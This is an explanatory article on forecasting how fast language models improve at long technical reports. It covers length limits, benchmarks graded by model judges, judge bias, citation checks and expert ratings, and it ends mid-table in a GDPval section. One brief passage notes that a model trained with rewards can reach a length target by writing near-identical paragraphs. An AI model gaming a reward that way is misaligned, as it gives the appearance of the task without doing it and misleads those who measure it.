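# Forecasting how fast language models improve at long technical writing

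## What is being forecast?

Long technical documents, such as reports, literature reviews, research papers and reference articles, explain or argue a specialised matter over several thousand words, and must be accurate, sourced and coherent throughout. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write such documents on request. A forecast of the models' progress gives the probability that a model will write these documents at a given level by the end of a given year. The main difficulty is defining that level, because writing a long technical document takes several skills, which may not improve together.

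### The skills inside one document

One example of long technical writing is a 10,000-word review, for engineers at a water company, of methods for removing PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals) from drinking water. The writer has to find the studies, check what they measured, and select those that matter to a working plant, perhaps forty out of several hundred. The writer then has to arrange the material so that each step supports the next and leads to a recommendation. Terms, figures and assumptions have to stay consistent throughout, and the sentences have to be clear enough for an engineer to follow.

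Such a review can get every fact right and still fail on selection, because it lists two hundred results without indicating which five should decide the purchase. Its argument can also be orderly and pleasant to read but rely mainly on a paper that does not exist.

Inconsistency is the failure most specific to long documents. Suppose section 2 of a review on removing PFAS from water defines "removal" as the share of PFAS mass taken out, while section 7 compares two filters by how many compounds fall below the detection limit and also calls that "removal". Each section is fine by itself, so someone who read only one would not notice the problem, but the recommendation at the end could still be wrong.

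These skills also differ in how much work they take to check. A reader can judge clarity from a page or two, but checking forty citations takes a specialist many hours. As a result, readers tend to trust a clearly written document more than it deserves.

### How models write, and how researchers grade the result

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. A token is usually about three-quarters of an English word, so the PFAS review takes more than 13,000 of these steps. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, attribute the decay of long outputs to small errors in token choice that build up, each moving the text a little further from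 anything the model can continue well.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both qualify. The models that qualify change over time, so a forecast about frontier models in 2029 is about systems that nobody has built yet.

Researchers compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For arithmetic, the scoring rule is an answer key. A review of water treatment has no answer key, so graders mark it against a rubric, a list of separate criteria. Experts are slow and expensive, so the grader is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's text.

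*LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines these elements in an early benchmark for long writing. GPT-4o, then a frontier model, scored responses to 120 writing requests from 1 to 5 on each of relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. These criteria cover most of what the PFAS review needs, but accuracy is the weak one. GPT-4o received the request and the response but no sources, so it could only score whether the claims looked right.

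Developers can also use grades to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied this to long writing, with separate rewards for length, format and general quality. The quality reward was learned from human preferences between pairs of texts. The format reward also penalised repetition, because a model can otherwise reach its length target by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

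Training raised the model's rating in head-to-head comparisons with other models, the measure Wu and colleagues chose, from about 200 to over 600. Versions that planned before writing reached about 1,200, and further training on books, reports and papers raised that to around 1,400. Part of the gain may reflect preferences common to the judge and the quality reward, because the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B as the judge and had also built the reward from it. They also say the quality reward does not cover fine-grained factuality, so a model trained this way could improve on every reward without citing more reliably.

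### Two ways to forecast a capability

Forecasters can estimate when models will reach a given score by extending the trend in past scores. In an invented example, the best score on a writing benchmark was 40% two years ago, 50% last year and 60% now. A straight line through these scores reaches 80% two years from now. The line would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible, so forecasters often draw it in log-odds, a scale on which the score can keep rising but never reaches 100%.

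The other way is to set aside the details of this benchmark and calculate the base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened within a comparable time. Suppose models once scored 60% on each of twenty earlier benchmarks, and reached 80% within two years on eight of them. The base rate is then eight in twenty, or 40%.

Extending the trend line puts the milestone two years away, but counting past cases gives only a 40% chance of reaching it by then. The estimates differ because the first is based on the steady rise in this score and the second on how often similar trends have changed course, and neither takes account of the other's evidence.

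The twenty benchmarks in the example form the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates the base rate. Much of the disagreement over base rates is about which cases belong in this set, and there is no formula for choosing it. A class of all language benchmarks has plenty of cases, but many of them involve short answers with one right solution. A class limited to long documents graded by experts is much more like the PFAS review, but it might hold only three or four cases, too few for a reliable base rate.

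Both methods need an exact threshold of performance so that they can forecast when models will reach it. For example, the threshold could be that water engineers, without knowing who wrote each review, prefer the model's 10,000-word review to a consultant's in at least half of 50 pairs. This is more precise than "models write as well as experts," which is too vague to forecast.

Resolution is the decision, made by rules fixed beforehand, on whether the forecast event happened. For the 50 pairs, the rules would have to cover who picks the topics and the engineers, whether the model may search the web, how to treat a tie, and what happens if nobody has run the comparison by the deadline. The last rule matters because 50 commissioned reviews are expensive, and models could cross a threshold of this kind without anyone paying to find out.

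Calibration describes a forecaster's record over many forecasts. A weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. A single forecast about technical writing in 2029 cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, so the only evidence comes from many earlier forecasts on similar questions.

### The old limit on length

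Until recently, a much simpler threshold was whether a model could produce 10,000 words at all. In the summer of 2024, models could not. Bai and colleagues asked eight models, four of them commercial, for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, and every model's output levelled off at around 2,000 words. The longest requests in their benchmark averaged 8,000 words. In response to these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 2,399 words on average and GPT-4o wrote 1,549.

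The models ended their responses well before reaching the vendors' caps on a single output, so the caps don't explain why the responses were short. The cap for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. GPT-4o mini had a cap four times as high but averaged only 1,631 words on the same requests.

Bai and colleagues traced the cause to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from sample requests paired with good replies. Hardly any of those replies were longer than 2,000 words. To test this, they trained three versions of the open model GLM-4-9B on replies of at most 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, respectively. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words.

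A limit with that cause is easy to remove, and the paper that documented the 2,000-word ceiling also describes two ways past it. The first is AgentWrite, a program that has a model draft a plan with a word count for each paragraph and then write the paragraphs in order, with the earlier text in view. With it, GPT-4o reached about 20,000 words. For the second, the researchers used AgentWrite to make 6,000 long examples and added them to the training data of small open models, which could then write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in one go. Anyone who had taken the ceiling as a measure of ability could easily have predicted that 10,000 words was years away.

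The extra length came with a small loss of clarity and coherence. When AgentWrite replaced plain GPT-4o on requests for 2,000 words or more, the average score for breadth and depth across the whole benchmark rose from 78.1 to 83.1 out of 100, but clarity fell from 93.8 to 89.6 and coherence from 95.2 to 93.3. Coherence dropped to 88.5 when the model wrote its paragraphs in parallel, without access to the others. GPT-4o was grading its own output and the differences are modest, so one shouldn't conclude too much from them. They do fit what one would expect from the PFAS review, where adding material is easier than keeping it consistent.

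Many models still had this limit in May 2025. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests of 16 to 8,192 words, with further trials up to 32,000, and almost all fell short of the maximum output their vendors claimed. On requests for an exact length, 23 of the 26 scored below 60 out of 100. These scores make the errors look larger than they were, because the scoring formula gives a text only 10% too short about 61. The highest score, 75.4, went to o3-mini, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

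The more recent *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. It tested models on stories of 100 sections, which works out to a target of about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 176. In the wider test, some models wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last. But the commercial models in that comparison date from 2024, so a forecaster who dated the result to 2026 would place the old ceiling on length about two years too late.

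Vendors have since raised their output limits considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the same figure for all four of its latest models, up from 32,000 for the older Claude Opus 4. Google's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* page lists 65,536. At three-quarters of a word per token, 128,000 tokens is about 96,000 words, though a reasoning model generally uses some of those tokens for its intermediate steps. A model can also deliver far less than its limit, as the models of 2024 did.

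There is a measurement of delivered length from one model generation back. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) collected 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models. The stories averaged about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 turbo and about 601,000 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 average is on the order of 100,000 words, ten times the length of the PFAS review, but it does not carry over to technical reviews because essays and scientific-style texts came out much shorter.

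Tanaka-Ishii instead set out to measure how much a long text reuses material it has already introduced. The method counts repeated strings of characters of every length. Averages for human-written books were stable regardless of the book's length. Stories from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini clearly differed from the books, which Tanaka-Ishii interprets as more local invention and less reuse of earlier material. The method does not directly measure quality, but a technical review depends on such reuse because its later sections have to use definitions from earlier ones.

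Roush and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test at the review's length, using only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When the models were asked for at least 2,000 words, at normal settings and free to stop, 90–93% of the texts avoided endless loops and, according to a model judge, stayed coherent throughout. The researchers then blocked the models from stopping and made them continue a piece of fiction to 16,000 tokens, about 12,000 words. The judge's scores started near 5 out of 10 and fell to about 2.5.

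The test is harsh because some of the models were tiny, none was a frontier model, and a story that should have ended at 3,000 words will naturally get worse if it has to go on to 12,000. But it does distinguish producing enough words from maintaining quality, and only the second is still in doubt. A useful threshold for long-form technical writing therefore assumes that a model can produce 10,000 words and specifies how accurate, well chosen and consistent they have to be.

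## What do automatically graded tests show about long reports?

Most of the recent tests that use model judges on long reports cover deep research systems, which combine a language model with software for searching the web, reading pages and writing a report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one. The best scores have risen since 2025, but the leaderboards alone don't show how much the models improved, because some of the rise comes from new judges and a good deal from better software around the model.

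### Scoring each text on its own

The simplest design gives the judge one document at a time. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 1,239 writing requests. Two language models drafted the requests, thirty annotators collected the source material they called for, and five experts revised the unrealistic requests. Academic and engineering tasks make up 187 of the requests, and the rest range from law and finance to advertising and fiction.

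For each request, a language model writes five criteria and describes what earns a high or a low mark on each. The judge scores the response from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the final score is the average of the five. To save computing, the researchers trained a small model, which they call a critic, to act as the judge.

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, had the best score, 8.55, when the test launched in March 2025. The other large general-purpose models scored between 7.0 and 8.4.

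A training experiment in the same paper casts doubt on what these scores measure. The researchers trained two small open models on 12,000 writing samples that the critic had selected. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.35 to 8.49 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 7.43 to 8.49, almost level with the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Wu, Mei and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic picks good samples, but the small models did nearly as well (8.45 and 8.46) when trained on all 24,000 samples without selection. Thousands of examples can teach a small model the expected form of a report, but not everything a large model knows about water chemistry, so if the two score about the same, the score probably depends mostly on form.

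The critic may not have received much of the longer texts either. Models could write up to 16,000 tokens, but the researchers capped the critic's input at 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The requests, including their source material, average 1,546 tokens. If the cap covers both request and response, the critic received only the opening of most long answers. WritingBench is reasonable evidence that a model follows instructions about style and format, but weak evidence of how well it would write a 10,000-word review.

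### Comparing a report with a reference

According to *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), judges that score reports in isolation also tend to give all of them high marks. The paper's grading method, RACE, therefore has the judge compare each report with a reference report on the same task. The benchmark has 100 research tasks across 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Specialists with doctorates or long professional experience proposed the tasks, and the researchers matched the mix of topics to that of 44,019 real research requests from a chatbot's logs.

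RACE starts with four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge sets a weight for each dimension to suit the task, then writes specific criteria within each one and weights those too. Next it reads the report and the reference together and scores both on every criterion. The weighted scores add up to one total, S, for each document, and the final score is:

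score = 100 × S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A score of 50 means that the judge gave both documents the same total. The references are reports that Google's Gemini Deep Research generated in or around April 2025, so a score of 50 represents that product's level at the time, not a human expert's.

Suppose the judge grades the PFAS review with weights of 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.35 for insight, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability. The model's review gets 8, 7, 9 and 8 out of 10, for a total of 7.85. The reference gets 7, 7, 8 and 8, for a total of 7.35. The score is 100 × 7.85 / (7.85 + 7.35), or 51.6.

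The formula leaves little room above that. In this example, a perfect review, with 10 on everything, would score only 57.6. A score of 80 would require four times the reference's total, which is possible only if the reference is terrible. Extending a line through RACE scores towards 100 therefore gives an impossible forecast. Drawing the line in log-odds doesn't help, because the curve still approaches 100.

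At launch in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the best score, 48.88, and OpenAI's system was second with 46.98. Gemini was in effect being scored against its own earlier reports, so one would expect a result near 50.

### Marking against a list

A judge has less to decide if it works from a checklist of what the report should contain. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) uses a checklist method called CLEAR to grade the kinds of documents that experts write in their jobs. The checklist comes from a rubric designed by experts. A model extracts what the graded document contains on each item, then does the same for a reference document written by a human. A judge then compares the two completed checklists.

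Precision is the share of items on which the reference covers everything in the model's entry, and recall is the share on which the model's entry covers everything in the reference. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low. If the reference covered the model's entry on six of ten checklist items for the PFAS review, and the model's entry covered the reference on four, F1 would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.48. A true and useful addition can lower the model's score because the reference doesn't contain it.

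*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) splits the reference into separate requirements. A language model extracted them from expert-written articles, and the list was then filtered and revised with the help of specialists. The result was 9,430 yes-or-no rubrics for 132 tasks, or about 71 per task. Each rubric names a fact or an inference, and the judge decides whether the report contains it. The score is the average share of rubrics that a report meets. Systems may not rely on the original article, and a rubric scores −1 if the supporting sentence cites that article.

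These rubrics test selection more directly than the other designs do, but against one expert's choices. A PFAS review that based its recommendation on five equally good studies the expert had not chosen would lose marks.

Perplexity's benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), has weighted rubrics, grounded in expert knowledge, for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Its 100 tasks come from tens of millions of requests to Perplexity's own deep research product, which also came first in the paper's results. Some of the tasks don't call for a long document. One published example asks who designed three treehouses at a botanical garden in 2008.

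In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), experts wrote over 2,500 criteria for about 100 prompts. Some criteria have negative weights, so a report can lose points for what it includes as well as for what it omits.

### How much scores have risen

The most useful recent figures come from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) by Meituan, a Chinese technology company. It reproduces the official leaderboards as of 14 September 2026 and adds scores for Meituan's system and three commercial products. Steel's online leaderboard *DRACO* (2026), last updated on 23 June 2026, collects results from several companies on the DRACO test.

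| Test | Tasks | Who wrote the criteria | Earlier best (judge) | Later best (judge) | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 1,239 | A language model | 8.55 out of 10, March 2025 (trained critic) | – | – |
| DeepResearch Bench | 100 | The judge, within four fixed dimensions | 48.88, June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro); 49.98 for the same system under GPT-5.5 | 55.99, September 2026 (GPT-5.5) | Yes, from 49.98 |
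| DeepResearch Bench II | 132 | A language model, with expert revision | 43.00, older systems (GPT-5.5) | 51.35, September 2026 (GPT-5.5) | Roughly |
| DRACO | 100 | Experts | 70.5%, February 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 86.4%, June 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | No |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | Experts | – | 79.83, September 2026 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – |

The DeepResearch Bench leaderboard now uses GPT-5.5 as its judge instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both judges ranked the four deep research systems from the launch in the same order, but GPT-5.5 scored them 0.8 to 1.1 points higher. With GPT-5.5 as the judge for both, the top score rose from 49.98 to 55.99 in fifteen months, a gain of 6.0 points. Under the benchmark's formula, 55.99 means that the judge scored the best system's reports about 27% higher than the reference reports.

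The best entry at each date comes from a different developer, so single products are also worth tracking. Meituan ran ChatGPT's deep research with GPT-5.6 Sol and got 54.95, against 47.84 for OpenAI's launch system under the same judge. Google's product got 50.21 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, against 49.98 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a forecast of steady improvement would have been wrong for that product. However, Flash models are Google's lighter line, so this isn't a comparison of two flagships.

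On DeepResearch Bench II, the best score rose by 8.4 points under one judge. The top scorer is Meituan's own system, and Meituan tested some of the system's design choices on parts of the same benchmark. The three commercial products scored between 46.7 and 48.2, about four to five points above the earlier best of 43.0.

The scores for separate dimensions are more informative about writing. All four newer systems scored above 81 for presentation but below 47 for information recall. The best older system already scored 84.9 for presentation, so most of the recent progress came from finding more of what the experts had found. The typical report is now tidy and readable but leaves out over half of the facts on the list.

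Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page gives a higher best score, 56.1%. Mercor, which supplies expert work to AI developers, used 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria instead of the full set, so its figure doesn't belong in the same series.

DRACO's apparent gain is the largest and the least reliable. The often-quoted range from 41.9% to 70.5% compares different systems within one paper, so it isn't a trend. The later rise to 86.4%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, coincided with a change of judge from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Opus 4.6. Steel reports that Anthropic found swapping judges moves DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, so the new judge could account for the whole 16-point rise.

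Claude Opus 4.8 has two DRACO scores, 80.4% from Anthropic and 58.8% from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. Steel attributes the gap to the judge. Part of it could also come from the reports themselves, because Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort with a budget of about a million tokens. The fairest series on DRACO is Anthropic's, which used a single judge and a similar procedure, and runs from 77.7% for Opus 4.7 to 86.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic built the judge and all the models in that series.

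### Better models or better software

A deep research score measures a whole system, and the software around the model can matter as much as the model. Meituan measured this by changing one part at a time. It began with an older LongCat model in a simple loop of searching, reading and then writing the report directly. It then put the same model into new software that plans the report, has separate copies of the model research and write the sections, and edits the result. Finally, it replaced the older model with the current one.

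The new software raised the average score on three benchmarks from 47.0 to 58.1, and the new model raised it to 62.1, so the software accounts for 11 of the 15 points gained. The software's share was larger on DeepResearch Bench II, where it raised the score from 33.1 to 48.7 before the new model added another 2.7 points. Some of this gain comes from extra computing, since the software can call the model up to 600 times for one report.

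Meituan's comparison has no run of the new model in the simple loop, which might have shown a larger gain from the model. The DRACO results happen to include all four combinations for two Claude models, under one judge:

- With only web search and code execution, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.7% and Opus 4.6 scored 59.8%.
- Inside Perplexity's system, they scored 67.2% and 70.5%.

The newer model scored 13 points higher than the older one on its own, but only 3 points higher inside Perplexity's software. The software added 20 points to the older model's score and 11 to the newer one's. Perhaps the newer model can do some things on its own that the older model needed the software for, such as planning and checking its searches. Or the remaining points may be harder to get. Perplexity wrote the test and built the software, so gains of this size may not carry over to other tests.

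Poor software can also make a model look less capable than it is. *DREAM* (2026) tested Smolagents Open Deep Research, a free system, running Claude Opus 4.6. The system scored close to zero on citations because its reports rarely tied a claim to a particular source. The same model ranked first in the DRACO paper's table when it ran in Perplexity's software.

A trend through the best scores mixes improvement in models with improvement in the software around them. A developer can switch from a simple loop to planned, section-by-section writing only once, so the gain from that switch is little help in predicting next year's scores. Software may keep improving in other ways, but forecasters shouldn't count the jump from 33 to 49 on DeepResearch Bench II as a normal year's progress. They should also specify whether a threshold applies to a model with basic tools or to any system that someone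 can buy.

### What goes wrong as reports get longer

On WritingBench, most of the best models scored about the same whatever the input length, even though some requests came with more than 19,000 tokens of source material. Long outputs were harder to test because most models' outputs were limited to around 3,000 tokens. Quality stayed steady up to that length, except that smaller models began to repeat themselves.

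Deep research systems get past this limit by dividing the work, but the parts then have to be coordinated. In Meituan's system, each copy of the model writes its section without seeing the others, and an editing step then cuts or moves text in the assembled draft. The company describes a report on portfolio management, with 19 subsections, in which two sections explained the same findings by the economists Fama and French. The editing step kept the full explanation in one section and made the other refer readers to "S1.5". The heading of the section it meant did not include that number, so readers could not follow the reference.

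This is a milder form of the PFAS review's problem with "removal". The report also left out several topics that the benchmark required, even though its plan had been criticized and revised once.

Dividing the work still raised the average score. When Meituan had one copy of the model research and write the whole report from the same plan, the score on a subset of DeepResearch Bench II fell from 48.7 to 45.6. Removing the editor lowered it only to 48.6. This suggests either that the editing does little or that the rubrics barely measure what it does. The second is quite plausible, because a report graded against a list of required facts earns no credit for cutting a repetition.

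Grading reports against lists of required facts encourages length, because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a rubric. DeepResearch Bench II doesn't penalize surplus material unless it cites the forbidden article. Meituan admits that its reports can be long, dense or repetitive. On the original DeepResearch Bench, its reports clearly beat the references on comprehensiveness (56.2) but fell just short of them on readability (50.0).

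Three rounds of more thorough editing raised a judge's preference on readability from an even 50 to 54, a small gain for the extra work. Revising a report in response to feedback can also damage its earlier coverage or citations, as systems did in 2026 work by Chen and colleagues that Meituan cites.

### Checking the citations

RACE cannot detect bad citations, because the graders clean up the citation formatting before the report is judged and the judge never opens the sources. Du and colleagues built a separate test, FACT, to check them. A model extracts every statement in the report that comes with a web address and merges duplicates. Software downloads each cited page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements that are supported, and the number of supported statements measures how much the report documents.

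Systems with similar scores for report quality can differ widely in citation accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search scored 40.7 on RACE, which grades report quality, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 40.2. Claude's citation accuracy was 94%, while Sonar's was 39%, meaning that most of Sonar's citations failed the check.

Among the deep research systems at launch, Gemini's gave by far the most supported statements, averaging 111 per report with 81% accuracy, which implies about 25 unsupported statements in each report. Perplexity's gave 31 supported statements with 90% accuracy, which implies three or four unsupported ones. The shorter list might be better for the PFAS review, since the engineers have to find the bad citations themselves.

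FACT checks only whether a page supports a statement, and the page itself can be wrong or come from a company with a product to sell. *Dr. Bench* (2025) addresses the second problem by listing trustworthy sources for each of its 214 tasks, so that graders can check whether a report uses them. According to *DEER* (2025), LiveResearchBench includes citation accuracy among its model judge's criteria and sets tasks on the live web. Live tasks keep the test realistic, but the available pages change between runs, which makes a trend over several years harder to interpret.

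Citation accuracy is probably the part of long-form technical writing that readers most need forecasts for, but there is no good trend line for it. The official version of FACT now uses GPT-5.4 Mini instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so new figures don't continue the old series, and Meituan reported no FACT results for its system. Meituan did report citation quality on ResearchRubrics, where the three strongest systems scored between 64 and 67 and Google's scored 33. All four did much better on the explicit requirements of the task, with scores from 76 to 87.

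### How far the judges agree with people

For WritingBench, five annotators with a background in linguistics compared pairs of responses to 300 requests. The trained critic agreed with them 83% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 87% of the time when it used criteria written for each request. With one fixed set of criteria for all requests, Claude's agreement dropped to 65%. These are decent figures for general writing, but they don't show that the critic can judge engineering, because the annotators were linguists rather than engineers.

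Du and colleagues used more than 70 annotators with relevant expertise, three of whom scored the reports of four systems on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. RACE's preference between two reports matched the experts' preference 71.3% of the time, while the experts matched each other 68.4% of the time. The researchers conclude that RACE is reliable. It does seem about as good as another expert, but that isn't a very high standard, since the experts disagreed with each other on nearly a third of the pairs.

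The paper also reports a correlation of 0.995 between the average scores from RACE and from the experts, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. That figure is based on only four systems, and a judge with a plain prompt and no criteria reached 0.989. Within single tasks the correlation was about 0.60, even after the researchers dropped the 13 tasks on which the experts agreed least. Averages over many reports can therefore rank systems fairly well, but the score of any one report is only a rough estimate of its quality.

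Rankings also change less than scores do when the judge changes. *DREAM* found only minor shifts in scores and nearly the same order when it changed judges. *DRBench Pro* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 Deep Research beat Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research, in line with results for the same product families on three other benchmarks. Changing the judge moves scores much more on DRACO than on DeepResearch Bench, probably because their formulas differ. A strict judge marks down both documents in DeepResearch Bench's RACE comparison, so the ratio barely changes, whereas each stricter decision on DRACO's yes-or-no rubric lowers the score directly.

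Judges might favour models from their own family. When DeepResearch Bench launched, a Gemini model judged the reports, an earlier Gemini product had written the references, and Gemini ranked first. But when GPT-5.5 took over as judge, Gemini's lead over OpenAI's system grew slightly, from 1.9 to 2.1 points. The Gemini judge in the DRACO paper also scored Google's system well below Perplexity's, which ran on Claude. These results make a large family bias unlikely for those judges. The Claude judge behind Anthropic's DRACO scores could still be biased, and the references on DeepResearch Bench could still favour reports that resemble Gemini's.

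Other biases do show up. Du and colleagues clean up citations before grading because long or complicated ones distort the judge's scores. Swapping the order of the report and the reference lowered agreement with the experts from 71.3% to 69.6%. Meituan notes that grading the same text again can produce different rubric decisions. Effects of this size mattered little when DeepResearch Bench launched, because the scores of its four deep research systems were spread over almost nine points. In September 2026 the top three entries were within 0.9 points of each other, and a judge that agrees with experts on 71% of pairs gives little reason to believe the first is better than the third.

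## What do human experts say about the models' documents?

People who do a job for a living can tell whether a document would be usable in it, which a checklist of required facts does not establish. Researchers have collected tens of thousands of judgements from such experts, and these are more favourable to the models than the low recall scores on DeepResearch Bench II would suggest. However, most of the documents they judged were short. As documents get longer and closer to original research, the judgements become scarcer and less favourable.

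### Sixty thousand ratings of short answers

The largest collection of ratings comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gathered 60,845 ratings of answers that 41 language models gave to ordinary work tasks. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

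The researchers had GPT-4 go through O*NET and keep the tasks on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned each task into concrete examples of about 150 words or fewer. In one, a waiter whose till has failed must write three bills by hand for a party of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. In another, an IT administrator must plan a training session for 25 colleagues who are moving to a new login system.

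Five models answered each example. An American worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated the five answers from 1 to 9, as a hypothetical manager would. The researchers did not tell the raters that AI had written the answers. A score of 1 to 3 means that an answer is not useful, 4 to 6 means that it is useful after editing, and 7 to 9 means that it needs no edits.

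| Quality without edits | Score | Share of all answers | Projection for frontier models, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or more | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| As good as an average worker's | 8 or more | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27.0% | 78–91% |

The raters' comments show some of what separates bad answers from good ones. One model charged the waiter's customers twice for the same plate of calamari. Another turned the administrator's requirements into section headings with almost nothing under them. A third wrote that its hotel rota met the labour budget and the rules on rest but never added up the hours, while a better answer listed every shift. Technical reports can have the last two faults too, with a heading or a confident sentence in place of the missing work.

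The shares in the table average over every model in the survey, including old, small ones such as Llama 2 7B, so they understate what the best models of the time could do. The shares may also be too high. By subtraction, 10.3% of answers scored 7, 22.7% scored 8 and 27% scored 9, and it would be surprising if this mixed pool of models beat the average worker more often than it matched one. The raters had no human answer to compare with, so they relied on their own idea of average work. Nearly every answer also had only one rater, since 12,078 examples with five answers each come to about 60,000, so there is no way to tell how often two workers would have agreed.

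Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the log-odds of a score of 7 or more fall by 0.27, which lowers a 60% chance of success to about 53%. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete, had earlier found that the log-odds of success fell four times as steeply on software and research tasks, which would lower the same 60% to 34%.

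Mertens and colleagues checked whether their raters' rough estimates of task length could explain the difference. The estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which the researchers consider implausible. They think the kind of work matters more, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers and their own don't.

The flat slope may partly mean that a model can outline a big job almost as well as a small one, which is a less encouraging explanation for anyone interested in long documents. The researchers capped every answer at 700 words to spare the raters. One task, which would take a person about a week, asks for a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturing company, with a curriculum, selection criteria, a measurement plan and a plan for handling risks. A specialist with a week would produce a substantial document, but the models had the same word limit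 for this task as for the waiter's bills.

None of the 60,845 answers is anywhere near as long as the PFAS review, but some are closer to it in subject. Mertens and colleagues published a breakdown by field in April 2026, using a smaller sample. In it, 52.8% of answers in architecture and engineering and 51.8% in the life, physical and social sciences were at least minimally sufficient, compared with about 60% overall. Success in engineering also fell faster with length, by about 11 points for a task ten times as long, though that estimate is based on only 580 ratings.

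The survey is more useful for measuring progress. Workers rated old and new models in the same survey, between September 2025 and July 2026, so a change of standards can't explain the trend, as it can when a leaderboard switches to a new judge. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate was about 60% for the frontier models of spring 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3, and above 70% for those of summer 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

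Models' success rates on short and long tasks rose at a similar pace, by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues call this a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which models would quickly go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length.

The projections for 2030 extend this trend, and each range covers tasks of different lengths. The researchers describe the projections as an upper bound, because progress could slow as computing gets more expensive, hardware approaches physical limits and better algorithms become harder to find. They also warn that other plausible curves would give different dates near the top of the scale, where there is little data. The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so the projections extend about a year and a half of progress more than four years ahead.

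In the April version, with just over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, the researchers projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029 for minimally sufficient work. The July projection is higher, at 88% to 97%, mostly because it looks one year further ahead. Under the July trend, the odds of success grow by about half every year, which would turn 80% into 86% and 95% into 97%.

The larger sample seems to account for the rest, and it also changed the starting point. In April the researchers estimated that the frontier models of spring 2024 succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting three to four hours. The coefficients published in July give about 57% for the same models and tasks, a difference equal to eight months of progress at the measured pace.

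In *How will AI automation hit*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, Murray quotes Mertens warning against reading the success rates as the share of tasks firms could automate today. One reason is that the models received all the information they needed. For the PFAS review, finding that information is a large part of the job.

### Blind comparisons with professionals' work

In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, graders compare a model's work directly with a person's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who turned work from their own jobs into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. The published comparisons use 220 of these tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

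A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the files and unlabelled pieces of work to rank. One comparison takes over an hour. For the first results, each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The headline score is the share of comparisons that the model's work wins or ties.

| Model | Score | Published | Grading |
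|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| o3 | 35.2% | October 2025 | Professionals |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | October 2025 | Professionals |
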